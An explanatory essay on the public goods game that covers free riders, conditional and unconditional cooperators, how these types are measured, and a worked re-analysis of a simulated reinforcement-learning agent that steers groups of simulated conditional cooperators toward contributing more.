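# Steering cooperation in groups that mix free riders, unconditional cooperators and conditional cooperators

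## The public goods game, the three types of player and the steering agent

A public good is one that every member of a group can enjoy, including members who did nothing to provide it. Law enforcement, public schooling and a stable climate are standard examples. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work of providing it to others, and if enough members do that, the group ends up without the good. Researchers study this conflict with the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to contribute to a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally among all the players, regardless of how much each contributed. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* (Otten, Frey and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than a thousand studies have used the game.

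Some players contribute nothing and a few contribute generously, regardless of what the others do, while many give more when the others give more. Any attempt to raise a group's contributions has to deal with this mixture, whether it comes from a team leader, a volunteer who always goes first or a computer program that plays the game.

### One round of the game

The version that Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024) use in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* is easy to calculate with. Four players each receive one token per round and may contribute any fraction of it. The multiplier is 1.6. If aᵢ stands for the contribution of player i, that player's payoff for the round is

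πᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) + (1.6 ÷ 4) × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)

The first term is the part of the token that the player keeps, and the second is a quarter of the multiplied pool. Suppose Ana contributes her whole token, Ben and Carla contribute half a token each, and Dev contributes nothing. The pool holds 2 tokens, which the multiplier increases to 3.2, so each player receives 0.8.

| Player | Contributes | Keeps | Share of the pool | Payoff |
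|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Carla | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Ana gave the most and finished with less than the token she started with. If Dev had contributed his token too, the multiplied pool would have been 4.8 and each share 1.2. Dev would have earned 1.2 instead of 1.8, but the other three would each have earned 0.4 more.

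In any round, a token contributed by any player returns 0.4 to that player and 1.6 to the whole group, including the contributor. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner and adds 1 to the group's total. A player therefore earns 0.6 more by keeping a token, while the group earns 0.6 more if the player contributes it, whatever the others do. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 1.6; if nobody contributes, each earns 1. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) states that this conflict arises whenever the multiplier is larger than 1 and smaller than the number of players. With four players and a multiplier above 4, contributors would get back more than one token for each token they gave, so the conflict would disappear.

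Experiments vary the scale of the game more than its structure. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave each of four players 20 tokens and kept the return at 0.4. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, gave each player 100 tokens a round and used a multiplier of 1.5, so each contributed token returned 0.375. Whether the group plays once or repeatedly matters more than these differences in scale. Fischbacher and colleagues had people play only once so that nobody could give in order to influence later rounds. Mutzner and colleagues kept each group together for ten rounds, and Kulkarni and Brunswicker simulate 25. Steering usually needs repeated rounds because players have to see a contribution before they can react to it, although a single round in which one player moves first would also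 work.

### The types as lines on a graph

We can tell little about a player from one contribution. Dev may always give nothing, or he may have expected the others to give nothing and matched them. The types differ in how a player's contribution relates to the contributions of the others. This relation is easiest to picture as a line on a graph, with the others' average contribution on the horizontal axis and the player's own contribution on the vertical axis.

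A free rider's line is flat at zero. An unconditional cooperator's line is also flat, but high, because this player contributes a large amount whatever the others do. A conditional cooperator's line rises because this player contributes more when the others contribute more on average. If the line follows the diagonal, the player exactly matches the others' average. Ben's contribution of 0.5 in the worked round is on the diagonal, because the other three gave 1, 0.5 and 0, which averages 0.5. A hump-shaped contributor's line rises and then falls, because this player matches the others up to a point and gives less once they give a lot.

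Researchers can draw such a line for one person with the strategy method, in which people state in advance what they would give for each possible average contribution of the others. Fischbacher and colleagues used a table with 21 rows, one for every average from 0 to 20 tokens. A random draw then picked one member of each group whose table would count for real money, so any row could affect what people earned. They defined a free rider as someone who wrote zero in every row. For repeated games, *Cooperation in the face of disaster* instead fits a straight line to a player's contributions against the averages that the player saw one round earlier. The height of the line at zero measures how much the player gives when nobody else does, and its slope measures how strongly the player responds to what others give.

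Studies define the three types differently. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* counts a player as a free rider if the fitted line stays below half the endowment and as an unconditional cooperator if it stays above half. By that rule, someone whose giving rises from a tenth of the endowment to four tenths as the others give more is a free rider, even though a steering agent could make some use of that response. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* criticizes the many studies that call any constant contribution above zero unconditional cooperation, because that includes a person who always gives a tenth of their money. It reserves the term for people who always give more than 75%. The three bots that Mutzner and colleagues placed in their groups are pure cases. One always contributed everything, one matched the previous round's average and one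 always contributed nothing. For steering, the slope of the line matters most, and it is zero for players who always contribute everything or always contribute nothing.

In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) report that conditional cooperators are the most common of the three types and unconditional cooperators the rarest. The labels describe behaviour in a particular game. The same person may behave differently when the payoffs change, and Baader, Gächter and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation "is not a fixed trait".

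### What a conditional cooperator expects

Outside the strategy method, players usually decide before they know what the others will give in the same round, so a conditional cooperator acts on an expectation. This may be an expectation about what others will do or about what others think one ought to do, and the two can differ. For example, an official may expect most colleagues to take bribes and also expect most of them to disapprove of bribery.

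In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book on social norms, Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm as a rule that enough people in a population know and prefer to follow as long as they hold two beliefs. The first is that enough others follow the rule, which she calls an empirical expectation. The second is that enough others expect them to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. Some people must also believe that they could be sanctioned if they don't follow it.

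A norm can therefore exist while nobody obeys it, because people would be willing to follow it if others did but do not believe that they will. This situation is promising for a steering agent, which only has to change people's beliefs about each other.

Mutzner and colleagues say "injunctive" where Bicchieri says "normative", and Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, call the two expectations first-order and second-order beliefs. The ordinary strategy-method table varies only what the others give, not what they approve of. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, asked participants in a 28-round contribution game about both expectations every day. In eight of the rounds, they also asked what each person would contribute if the others gave much or little and approved of giving much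 or little.

A player's line can rise for reasons other than following a norm. Fischbacher and colleagues mention motives such as reciprocity and a dislike of unequal outcomes. A player with one of those motives may care a lot about what the others give but very little about what they approve of.

### The steering agent and its four levers

A steering agent is a group member, human or artificial, that aims to raise the others' contributions. In Kulkarni and Brunswicker's simulation, it is a learning program that takes one of the four seats and can only choose its own contributions. A planner steers from outside the game by changing ties, shares, rewards or penalties, and does not contribute itself. In either case, success means that the other players give more, so a steering agent's own tokens do not count. The marginal effect of steering is how much the others' contributions rise for each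 extra unit the steering agent contributes.

The simplest way for a steering agent to influence other players is to contribute more. In a group of four, if the agent gives one more token, the average contribution of each other player's groupmates rises by a third of a token. A player who matches that average exactly will then give a third of a token more in the next round, if they have that much left to give. Free riders and unconditional cooperators will give the same amount as before. This approach works only if other players respond to the agent's example and can see it. Participants in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment saw the group's total but not who gave what, so they could not distinguish one full contribution and one zero from two half contributions.

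A steering agent can also respond to the other players, giving after they give and holding back after they hold back. The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Responding can influence people who would never follow an example, because a selfish player who looks ahead may give now to keep the steering agent giving later. According to *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, this approach requires players to see enough of one another's past behaviour and to be likely to play again.

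The threat is weaker in a group than between two people. Giving a token costs Dev 0.6 after his own return. If one steering agent responds by giving a token it would otherwise have kept, Dev gets 0.4 back and is still 0.2 short, so he gains from giving only if a second player does the same. Ana also cannot withhold her token from Dev without withholding it from Ben and Carla, who may respond to her zero by giving less. A free rider in the strict sense ignores the threat altogether. A row of zeros from a single-round game could come from either that kind of free rider or a selfish person who would give if future rounds rewarded it.

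Talking covers requests, promises, arguments and announcements of intent. It is the most direct way to influence the second kind of expectation, because members can tell each other what they approve of, while a contribution shows only what somebody did. Listeners need not copy anyone's example, but they must believe what they hear and care about it. *Cooperation dynamics between persuasion-prone and persuasion-averse populations under random sequential guidance* (2026) models persuasion as a series of attempts in which persuasion-prone agents often resist at first and become more cooperative as the attempts add up.

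The remaining option is to change the game itself, through its payoffs or the ties between players. If a planner fines players more than 0.6 for each token they keep, contributing becomes the profitable choice for everyone, including Dev. He still counts as a free rider, because the definition concerns how he responds to changes in the other players' behaviour, not to changes in the rules. For ties, *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) describes a strategy called Out-for-Tat, in which two players break off contact once either of them defects. Neither fines nor broken ties require anybody to follow an example. Fines work only on players who care about their income, while expulsion also works on those who don't, because it removes them.

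These measures are not always available. Otten and colleagues note that residents do not choose who moves into their neighbourhood and that employees often have to work with whomever their employer picks. *Cooperation dynamics between persuasion-prone and persuasion-averse populations under random sequential guidance* warns that exclusion may also provoke retaliation from the people excluded. In *The Role of Leaders in Inducing and Maintaining Cooperation*, Kosfeld similarly argues that leaders should match their measures to the people involved, by showing trust so as not to discourage members who are already motivated, punishing to move those who are not, and trying to attract motivated people in the first place.

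### What a mixed group might change

Kulkarni and Brunswicker put their steering agent in groups with three conditional cooperators, and they name the absence of free riders and unconditional cooperators as a limitation. The limitation is serious because every player apart from the agent contributes more when the others contribute more. Free riders and unconditional cooperators contribute the same amount whatever the others do, so the agent's effect in a mixed group depends on the number of players of each type.

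The steering agent's effect could disappear if free riders pull the average contribution down faster than one contributor can raise it. It could also shrink because fewer players are left to respond. Unconditional cooperators might shrink it too, by bringing conditional cooperators close to their maximum contribution before the steering agent acts. But the effect could grow if a few steady contributors keep the average high enough for an early push to last, or if cooperation in a group with free riders would have collapsed without help, which leaves the steering agent more to gain. The effect may also differ across the four levers, because a free rider who ignores others' example may still respond to a fine.

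## How common each type is and how well types can be measured

Published estimates of the share of free riders in the public goods game include 10%, 20% and 30%. A steering agent's chance of sharing a group with a free rider depends heavily on which figure is right. The estimates differ partly because researchers ask people about their behaviour in different ways and draw the lines between types in different places. Differences in who took part may also contribute.

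### The strategy method step by step

Fischbacher and colleagues ran their experiment in Zurich with 44 students in their first two semesters, none of them studying economics. The students read the rules and correctly answered all ten control questions about the payoffs. Each then made two decisions without knowing what anyone else had chosen. They chose an ordinary contribution of between 0 and 20 tokens, and they filled in the contribution table, which had a row for each of the 21 possible averages of the others' contributions.

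A four-sided die then decided which member's contribution would come from their table. Suppose it picked the fourth member, and the other three had made ordinary contributions of 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Their average is 6, so the fourth member contributes whatever she wrote in the row for 6. If she wrote 5, the group contributes 23 tokens in all and each member receives 0.4 × 23 = 9.2. With the 15 tokens she kept, she ends up with 24.2. If she had written zero in that row, she would have ended up with 27.2, which is 3 tokens more.

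Optimism also cannot explain a rising line, because people filling in the table do not have to guess what the others will give.

Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators and 13 were free riders. Six were hump-shaped contributors, who on average roughly matched the others' contributions up to 10 tokens, then gave steadily less as the others gave more. A steering agent that pushed the average past 10 would start to reduce what these six gave. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others, which Fischbacher and colleagues offer as a reason why contributions decline over repeated rounds. Nobody gave a large amount in every row; the closest was a student who gave one token whatever the others did.

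The ordinary contributions fit the tables only roughly. The 13 free riders gave an average of 2.0 tokens in the ordinary decision, although all of them had filled their tables with zeros. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that a selfish player might give in the ordinary decision to get the person whose table counts to contribute. This is seldom profitable, though, because a player who adds a token needs that person to add 1.5 tokens in response to break even, and an exact matcher would add only a third of a token.

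### Sorting seven thousand tables

In a sample of 44, one student more or less moves a share by over two percentage points. Thöni and Volk therefore combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 people. They found that research teams had not always used the same criteria to identify the types. Fischbacher and colleagues, for instance, had picked out the hump-shaped tables by eye. Thöni and Volk wrote rules that a computer can apply:

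| Type | Rule for the contribution table |
|---|---|
| Free rider | Zero in every row |
| Unconditional cooperator | The same amount above zero in every row |
| Conditional cooperator | Giving never falls and rises at least once as the others give more, or its correlation with the others' average is at least 0.5 |
| Hump-shaped contributor | Giving rises up to some point and falls after it, exactly or as a clear trend |
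| Other | Any remaining pattern |

The original pattern held under these rules. Free riding was frequent, while "non-minimal, unconditional cooperation is very rare". "Non-minimal" excludes free riders, who also give a fixed amount, the minimum. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) puts the mean share of conditional cooperators in Thöni and Volk's review at 62%.

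A type label still leaves out a lot that a steering agent would want to know. Under the rules above, someone who writes zero in twenty rows and a single token in the last one is a conditional cooperator, although almost nothing the agent does would change how much they contribute. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, describe earlier data in which 551 people produced 397 different tables. Only two tables, all zeros and exact matching, were produced by more than a handful of people.

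Another method compares each person's table with a few templates and picks the nearest. In one template, a person gives half of what the other group members give, and Fallucchi and colleagues call people whose tables are closest to it weak conditional cooperators. Strong conditional cooperators, who match the others one for one or nearly so, made up 38.8% of the earlier data. When a steering agent in a group of four gives one more token, a strong conditional cooperator adds a third of a token and a weak one adds a sixth.

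Studies also define free riders differently. *No association between genetic variants in MAOA, OXTR, and AVPR1a* classifies anyone who never gives more than 4 of 20 tokens as a free rider, which includes the Zurich student who always gave one token. Thöni and Volk's rules classify the same student as an unconditional cooperator, and Fischbacher and colleagues put the student under "other patterns".

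### Types from repeated play

Researchers can also identify types without the table, by watching what people do. Using this approach, Kurzban and Houser (2005), in *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, classified 63% of their players as "reciprocal types", which corresponds to conditional cooperators. The rest included free riders and unconditional cooperators. Houser and Kurzban (2003), in *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics*, report the same percentage and describe the method in detail.

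Houser and Kurzban had 84 people at the University of Arizona play at least seven games each in groups of four, with new groups for every game. Each player had 50 tokens. A kept token earned its owner one cent, and a contributed token earned every member of the group half a cent. All four players first divided their tokens at the same time. They then took turns seeing the group's current total and could change their own contribution on each turn. The game had a 5% chance of ending after any turn, and only the final contributions determined earnings. The turns gave the researchers many decisions per person, each made knowing what the others were currently giving.

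One study fitted a straight line to each person's decisions. Like *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, it sorted people by whether the line stayed below half the endowment, stayed above it or crossed it on the way up. Free riders made up 20% of the people sorted.

That leaves 17% for steady cooperators and the few people whose lines fit no type. Later accounts sometimes give a higher share of cooperators. In *When cooperation begets cooperation*, McAuliffe, Wrangham and colleagues (2015) attribute to Kurzban and Houser a figure of 25% for "strong cooperators", which would bring the total in the 2003 paper to 108%.

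These data include steady cooperators, such as one person who contributed all 50 tokens regardless of what the others gave. But Houser and Kurzban's halfway mark, which they call arbitrary, puts more people in this group than the strategy method would. They would classify a player whose contributions rise from 26 to 50 tokens as the others give more as a cooperator, while Thöni and Volk would call the same player a conditional cooperator. Players also have another reason to give a lot because they take turns, and the next player sees the total and may respond to it. Some people in this category may therefore be trying to steer the group themselves, and others would still give more if a steering agent raised the average.

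Asking people what they expect others to give helps distinguish two kinds of high contributor. A conditional cooperator who expects everyone to be generous will give as much as an unconditional cooperator, but may stop when that expectation proves wrong. *Neural traits characterize unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators, and noncooperators in group‐based cooperation* addresses this by comparing people's contributions with their beliefs about what others would give. The 26 people in its most generous cluster gave on average 5.6 units more than they believed the others would, so optimism alone cannot explain their generosity.

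### Whether people keep their type

A classification is of little use to a steering agent if people change type between the measurement and the game. Fischbacher and colleagues asked their students to fill in the table again, hypothetically, after the experiment, and got almost identical answers. That was within one session. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, review studies with longer gaps and more repetitions:

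- Volk and colleagues measured people three times over five months. Half chose the same strategy every time, and 71% of those were conditional cooperators.
- Gächter and colleagues measured people twice, four months apart, and found stability rates of 66% and 59% in two versions of the game.
- Muller and colleagues had people fill in their strategies five times. Only 37% never changed, although earlier choices helped to predict later ones.
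- Brosig and colleagues, and later Andreozzi and colleagues, found that conditional cooperation became less common with repetition.

A type measured in spring is thus a fair guess about behaviour in autumn, and wrong for a large minority of people.

All of these studies kept the payoffs the same, but Baader and colleagues varied them. They used a two-person game in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees this before choosing. The second player's contribution table has just two rows, one for each choice the first player can make. The participants were 138 workers from an online job platform and, in a repeat of the experiment, 152 students in Nottingham. Each went through eight versions of the game without learning any results in between. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500. A second player who defected against a cooperator received 600 or 800 instead, and left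 the cooperator with between 20 and 180.

The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27% to 48% across the eight versions of the game, and the share of free riders from 40% to 59%. More than 70% of people changed their strategy at least once. They cooperated conditionally more often when defecting gained them less and when it hurt the other player more. In a further experiment with 64 versions, only 12% of second players always made the choice that paid them most after the first player cooperated, and only 6% always cooperated in return. For most people, then, a type describes what they do under particular payoffs. A planner who lowers the gain from free riding can expect some free riders to start cooperating when others do.

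It is less certain how far this carries over to the public goods game. Baader and colleagues note that Thöni and Volk found similar shares of conditional cooperators across the 17 experiments, even though group size and the return on a contribution varied. But each experiment had different participants, so the comparison cannot show whether any one person would have switched types. Baader and colleagues also cite two studies, one by Eichenseer and Moser and one by Mullett and colleagues, which found that people who cooperate conditionally in the two-person game also do so in the public goods game.

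The types are even less distinct outside the laboratory. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* describes clubs in which members help one another with their food orders. Most members had a usual role, but many changed roles from one order to the next. Even members who usually took more help than they gave sometimes helped others.

### Do rising tables show cooperation or confusion?

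The most serious objection to the classification is that many people may say they would contribute more when others do because they misunderstand the game. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play with computers, which have no welfare to care about, and found the same types. People who misunderstood how to earn the most also tended to cooperate more.

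The 2022 study repeated this with 845 people in Lausanne. Each filled in the table once for a group of humans and once for a group of three computer players that contributed at random. The instructions made clear that only the participant's own earnings were at stake in the computer group.

| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
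| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Someone who understands the payoffs and cares about fairness should match the contributions of human partners and contribute nothing when grouped with computers. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* found that only 7% of people did this, while 65% cooperated conditionally with both. Saving effort does not explain the result, because even when the table for the computer group was already filled with zeros, 37 of 64 people replaced them with a conditional pattern. A likely explanation is that people mistakenly think the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute, which would make matching seem profitable.

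*What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* separates the causes of this response in an experiment where 191 students in Prague filled in several tables. In the standard table, the rows stood for what their groupmates had really given. In another, they stood for the average of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution. Answers should not depend on such numbers, yet 40.8% of the students still counted as conditional cooperators, compared with 57.6% in the standard table, and the average slope fell only from about 0.49 to 0.32. About two thirds of the apparent response to other people therefore came from misunderstanding or from anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to whatever number one has just seen. Dislike of unequal payoffs accounted for about a quarter of the slope and conformity for a tenth. Reciprocity, meaning repaying groupmates for their generosity,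 accounted for almost nothing.

Fallucchi and colleagues have the best reply, because they made matching costly in a way that a confused person would overlook. In one of their games, a player earns the most by giving 7 of 20 tokens whatever the others do. If the others give 3 on average, a player who gives 7 instead of matching them earns £0.48 more, and each of the other three earns £1.60 more, so matching leaves everybody worse off. Most strong conditional cooperators gave the profitable amount when matching would have hurt the whole group and matched one for one when matching helped it. That is hard to do without understanding the payoffs. But strong conditional cooperators made up only a quarter of the participants in this experiment, and the result does not show that the many people whose tables merely slope upwards understood the payoffs too.

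Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, used instructions that told one group of students that giving zero maximizes a player's own income regardless of what the others do. Of these students, 66.7% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60.4% of those with standard instructions. If confusion caused conditional cooperation, the explanation should have made it less common. But with only 93 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only drops in ordinary contributions of about 3.8 tokens out of 20 or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

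A more recent exchange concerned how to measure whether players understand the game. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave people extra training and found that types did differ between human and computer groups, and that people contributed more to humans. By their own question, at most 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of the people in Wang and colleagues' second experiment still failed the 2016 study's question, which asks whether a player's most profitable contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that the experiments had no comparison group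 with ordinary training, and that people still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may explain the giving to computers. In the title of their reply to Strømland and colleagues, they argue that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

The 74% figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that training had removed the problem. Still, a player who matches others' contributions by mistake gives more when a steering agent gives more, just as a fair-minded player does. The two kinds of player should begin to behave differently later, as they see what they earn. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that contributions fell most when players were told their own payoffs. A steering agent that relies on confused players may therefore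 have a strong effect in the early rounds and a weaker one as they learn.

### The chance of drawing a mixed group

In a group of four with one steering agent, the other three members are drawn at random. If 20% of people are free riders, the chance that none of the three is a free rider is 0.8³, or 51%, so the chance of at least one is 49%. The same calculation with measured shares of free riders gives a wide range of results. The last column shows how often all three would be conditional cooperators, as in Kulkarni and Brunswicker's simulation.

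| Source of the shares | Free riders | At least one in three | Conditional cooperators | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 29.5% | 65% | 50% | 13% |
| Houser and Kurzban | 20% | 49% | 63% | 25% |
| *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* | 12% | 32% | 57.6% | 19% |
| *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, human groups | 9.9% | 27% | 75.5% | 43% |

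Even with the most favourable shares, fewer than half of randomly drawn groups of three consist entirely of conditional cooperators. With the 62% average from Thöni and Volk's review, 24% do. Most groups with free riders have only one. If 20% of people are free riders, 38% of groups have exactly one and 10% have two or three. With the Zurich shares, 44% have exactly one and 21% have two or three.

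Unconditional cooperators are much rarer. If "very rare" means 2% of people, a random group of three includes at least one with probability 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. The Zurich sample had none, but a sample of 44 is too small to rule them out, since it would miss them all about one time in fifteen even if they made up 6% of people. In the Prague data, 9.4% of students gave the same positive amount in every row, though that share includes anyone who always gave a little. At that rate, 26% of groups would include at least one. Under Houser and Kurzban's looser definition, the share is at most 17%, so at most 43% of groups would include one.

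These figures assume that groups form at random. Where people can choose their group, conditional cooperators may seek each other out and leave the free riders together. A steering agent would then find fewer groups with a single free rider, and more in which almost everyone or almost no one responds.

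## A simulated steering agent among conditional cooperators only

A steering agent that joins three random people will usually meet at least one who does not respond to it. Kulkarni and Brunswicker simulated the easier case, in which all three are conditional cooperators, using a 25-round game with the payoffs worked through earlier. They did not simulate mixed groups, but their equations are simple enough that we can work out what free riders would change.

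### How the simulated players learn

The three conditional cooperators follow the Bush-Mosteller rule, a model of learning that psychologists developed in the 1950s. A player does more of whatever earned at least a fixed aspiration level, A, and less of whatever earned below it. Kulkarni and Brunswicker set A to 1.0, which is what every player earns if nobody contributes.

Each player has an expected contribution, p. The program draws the actual contribution, a, at random from a bell curve centred on p with a standard deviation of 0.2. After the round, the player's payoff r produces a stimulus:

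s = tanh[β(r − A)]

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and β, the player's sensitivity, is 0.4. The player is satisfied if s is positive and dissatisfied if it is negative. A contribution counts as high if it reaches a threshold X of 0.4 and as low otherwise. Satisfied high givers raise p and satisfied low givers reduce it. Dissatisfied players do the opposite.

In the worked round from the first section, Ben gave 0.5 and earned 1.3. His stimulus is tanh(0.4 × 0.3), or 0.12. If his p was 0.5, it rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56. Ana gave 1 and earned 0.8, so her stimulus is −0.08 and her p falls from 1 to 0.92. Dev gave nothing and earned 1.8, so he is very satisfied and has no reason to change.

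This rule does not refer to what the other players gave. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to the public goods game and showed that it still produces conditional cooperation. A player earns more when others give generously, and a high giver who earns a good payoff tends to give more, so the player's contributions rise with the others'. Kulkarni and Brunswicker checked that their own players show the same pattern. The steering agent affects these players only through their earnings. The players have no beliefs about what others will do or approve of, although Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe the agent as establishing a social norm.

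The rule that Kulkarni and Brunswicker print differs from the original in two of its four lines:

| Last round | New p in Ezaki and colleagues | New p in Kulkarni and Brunswicker |
|---|---|---|
| High giver, satisfied | p + (1 − p)s | p + (1 − p)s |
| High giver, dissatisfied | p + ps | p + ps |
| Low giver, satisfied | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |
| Low giver, dissatisfied | p − (1 − p)s | p − ps |

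The original version keeps p between 0 and 1, but the printed version can push it outside that range. For example, Dev, with a p of 0 and a stimulus of 0.31, would end up with an expected contribution of −0.31. For players whose p is below one half, the printed version also makes low giving more persistent, because p falls faster after a satisfying round and rises more slowly after a disappointing one. The printed version may be a misprint. Kulkarni and Brunswicker share their code only on request, and it is unclear from the paper which version produced the results. Every change has the same direction in both versions.

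### What the steering agent learned to do

The fourth player is a neural network. Kulkarni and Brunswicker trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that shifts a program towards actions that earned more reward than expected while limiting how far it can move in one update. Training took four million steps. They trained two versions with different rewards. If j stands for the agent, the first version's reward in each round is the total that the other three players contribute:

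R(sum) = Σ aᵢ, over all players i except j

The second version's reward depends on how many of the three contribute more than half a token:

R(prop) = ¼ × (number of players i, except j, with aᵢ > 0.5)

Both versions of the reward count a token given in round 25 as much as one given in round 1, so a early loss of tokens is worthwhile if it leads to a larger gain later. Neither version includes the agent's own earnings.

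Each trained agent then played 10,000 games with three conditional cooperators. In the baseline, a fourth conditional cooperator took the agent's seat.

| | Baseline | Agent rewarded for the total | Agent rewarded for high contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' total over 25 rounds | 36.995 | 40.035 (+8.22%) | 40.268 (+8.85%) |
| Share of contributions above 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.552 (+12.42%) | 0.56 (+14.87%) |

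The last percentage is consistent with an unrounded share of 0.564. With so many games, the improvement over the baseline is not plausibly due to chance, but the difference between the two agents could be.

The effect is modest. Three players could give at most 75 tokens in 25 rounds, so the average contribution rose from 0.49 to about 0.54. Both agents gave heavily for about seven rounds and then cut back, though they still gave more than the baseline player. Kulkarni and Brunswicker do not report how many extra tokens this took, so the marginal effect of steering is unknown. An agent that gave half a token more than an ordinary player for only seven rounds would have given 3.5 extra tokens to gain a little over three, a marginal effect of about 0.9. Any extra giving in later rounds would reduce it.

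Conditional cooperators tended to follow one of two paths, which the averages don't show: a "doom loop" in which low contributions sank further, or an upward path on which high contributions kept growing. The agents made the upward path more common. Contributions started to climb noticeably around round 10, after the agents had cut back, and Kulkarni and Brunswicker conclude that by then the conditional cooperators were sustaining one another.

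That may have allowed the agents to give less, but it does not explain why they did, since giving tokens carried no penalty for them. One possible reason is that giving has less effect when fewer rounds remain. Another is that a generous agent also encourages low givers to stay low. A comparison with a player who gave a full token every round would have helped show how much the learned timing matters, but the experiment did not include one.

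Human groups can split in a similar way. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) found lasting high and low paths of cooperation in public goods games in 134 Honduran villages. Free riders made up 25.9% of the people on the low path and essentially none of those on the high one. But the study classified people by how they played in these same games, so this difference does not show that free riders caused the low paths.

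### How many free riders the rule can carry

The calculations from here to the end of the next subsection apply Kulkarni and Brunswicker's equations to groups they did not simulate, and are not part of their paper.

Suppose a player gives a and the other three give S in total. The player's payoff is 1 − 0.6a + 0.4S, which reaches the aspiration level of 1.0 when

S ≥ 1.5a

A player is satisfied if the others give, on average, at least half as much as the player does. Ana gave 1, so she needed a total of 1.5 from the others, but they gave only 1. Ben gave 0.5, so he needed 0.75, and he got 1.5.

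The table adds one or two free riders to the group of four, with and without a steering agent who gives 1. The third column shows what each conditional cooperator receives from the others if all conditional cooperators give the same amount, c. The last column shows how often a conditional cooperator who first gives at least 0.4 is dissatisfied after the first round when the simulated players instead choose their first contributions at random between 0 and 1.

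| Free riders | Steering agent | Others' total | Satisfied? | High starters dissatisfied after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 3c | Always | 22% |
| None | Yes | 2c + 1 | Always | 2% |
| One | No | 2c | Always | 54% |
| One | Yes | c + 1 | Always | 14% |
| Two | No | c | Never | 91% |
| Two | Yes | 1 | If c is at most ⅔ | 56% |

Without an agent, three equal givers can keep contributing alongside one free rider, but two givers cannot do so alongside two. If each of the two gives c, each receives c from the other but needs 1.5c to be satisfied. Both therefore give less, but they remain dissatisfied however little they give. The agent changes this because its token alone satisfies anyone who contributes at most two thirds of a token.

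The last column suggests that a steering agent can prevent more disappointments when the group includes one free rider. With no free riders, the agent prevents an average of 0.35 disappointments per group in the first round, because most high starters are satisfied without help. With one free rider, it prevents 0.48, even though only two conditional cooperators remain to benefit. With two free riders, it prevents 0.21, because only one conditional cooperator remains and the agent's token often isn't enough.

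The size of the response is less encouraging. Take a group in which every conditional cooperator gives 0.5 and has a p of 0.5. If an agent giving 1 replaces one of them, each remaining conditional cooperator's p ends up about 0.04 higher after that round than it otherwise would, whether the group has no free riders, one or two. Each free rider leaves one fewer conditional cooperator to respond, so the total gain in a single round falls from 0.12 with no free riders to 0.08 with one and 0.04 with two. Over many rounds, whether the agent turns a slow decline into a slow rise can matter more than the size of this gain.

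Free riders also make it harder for the agent to cut back. Among three conditional cooperators who all give c, each receives 2c from the other two, which is more than the required 1.5c, so the agent could stop giving and they would remain satisfied. If one of the three is a free rider, the other two each receive only c from the other, so the agent has to keep giving at least 0.5c. With two free riders, it has to give at least 1.5c, which is more than the remaining conditional cooperator gives. The learned strategy of giving heavily and then cutting back would still work with one free rider if the agent did not cut back too far. With two, it would fail unless the remaining conditional cooperator gave very little.

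These limits depend on the aspiration level. Ezaki and colleagues used a level of 0.9 in their main examples of the public goods game, which changes the condition to S ≥ 1.5a − 0.25. Two conditional cooperators can then tolerate two free riders without any help, as long as neither cooperator gives more than half a token. Kulkarni and Brunswicker chose the highest aspiration level at which Ezaki and colleagues reliably found conditional cooperation, so their players are relatively hard to satisfy.

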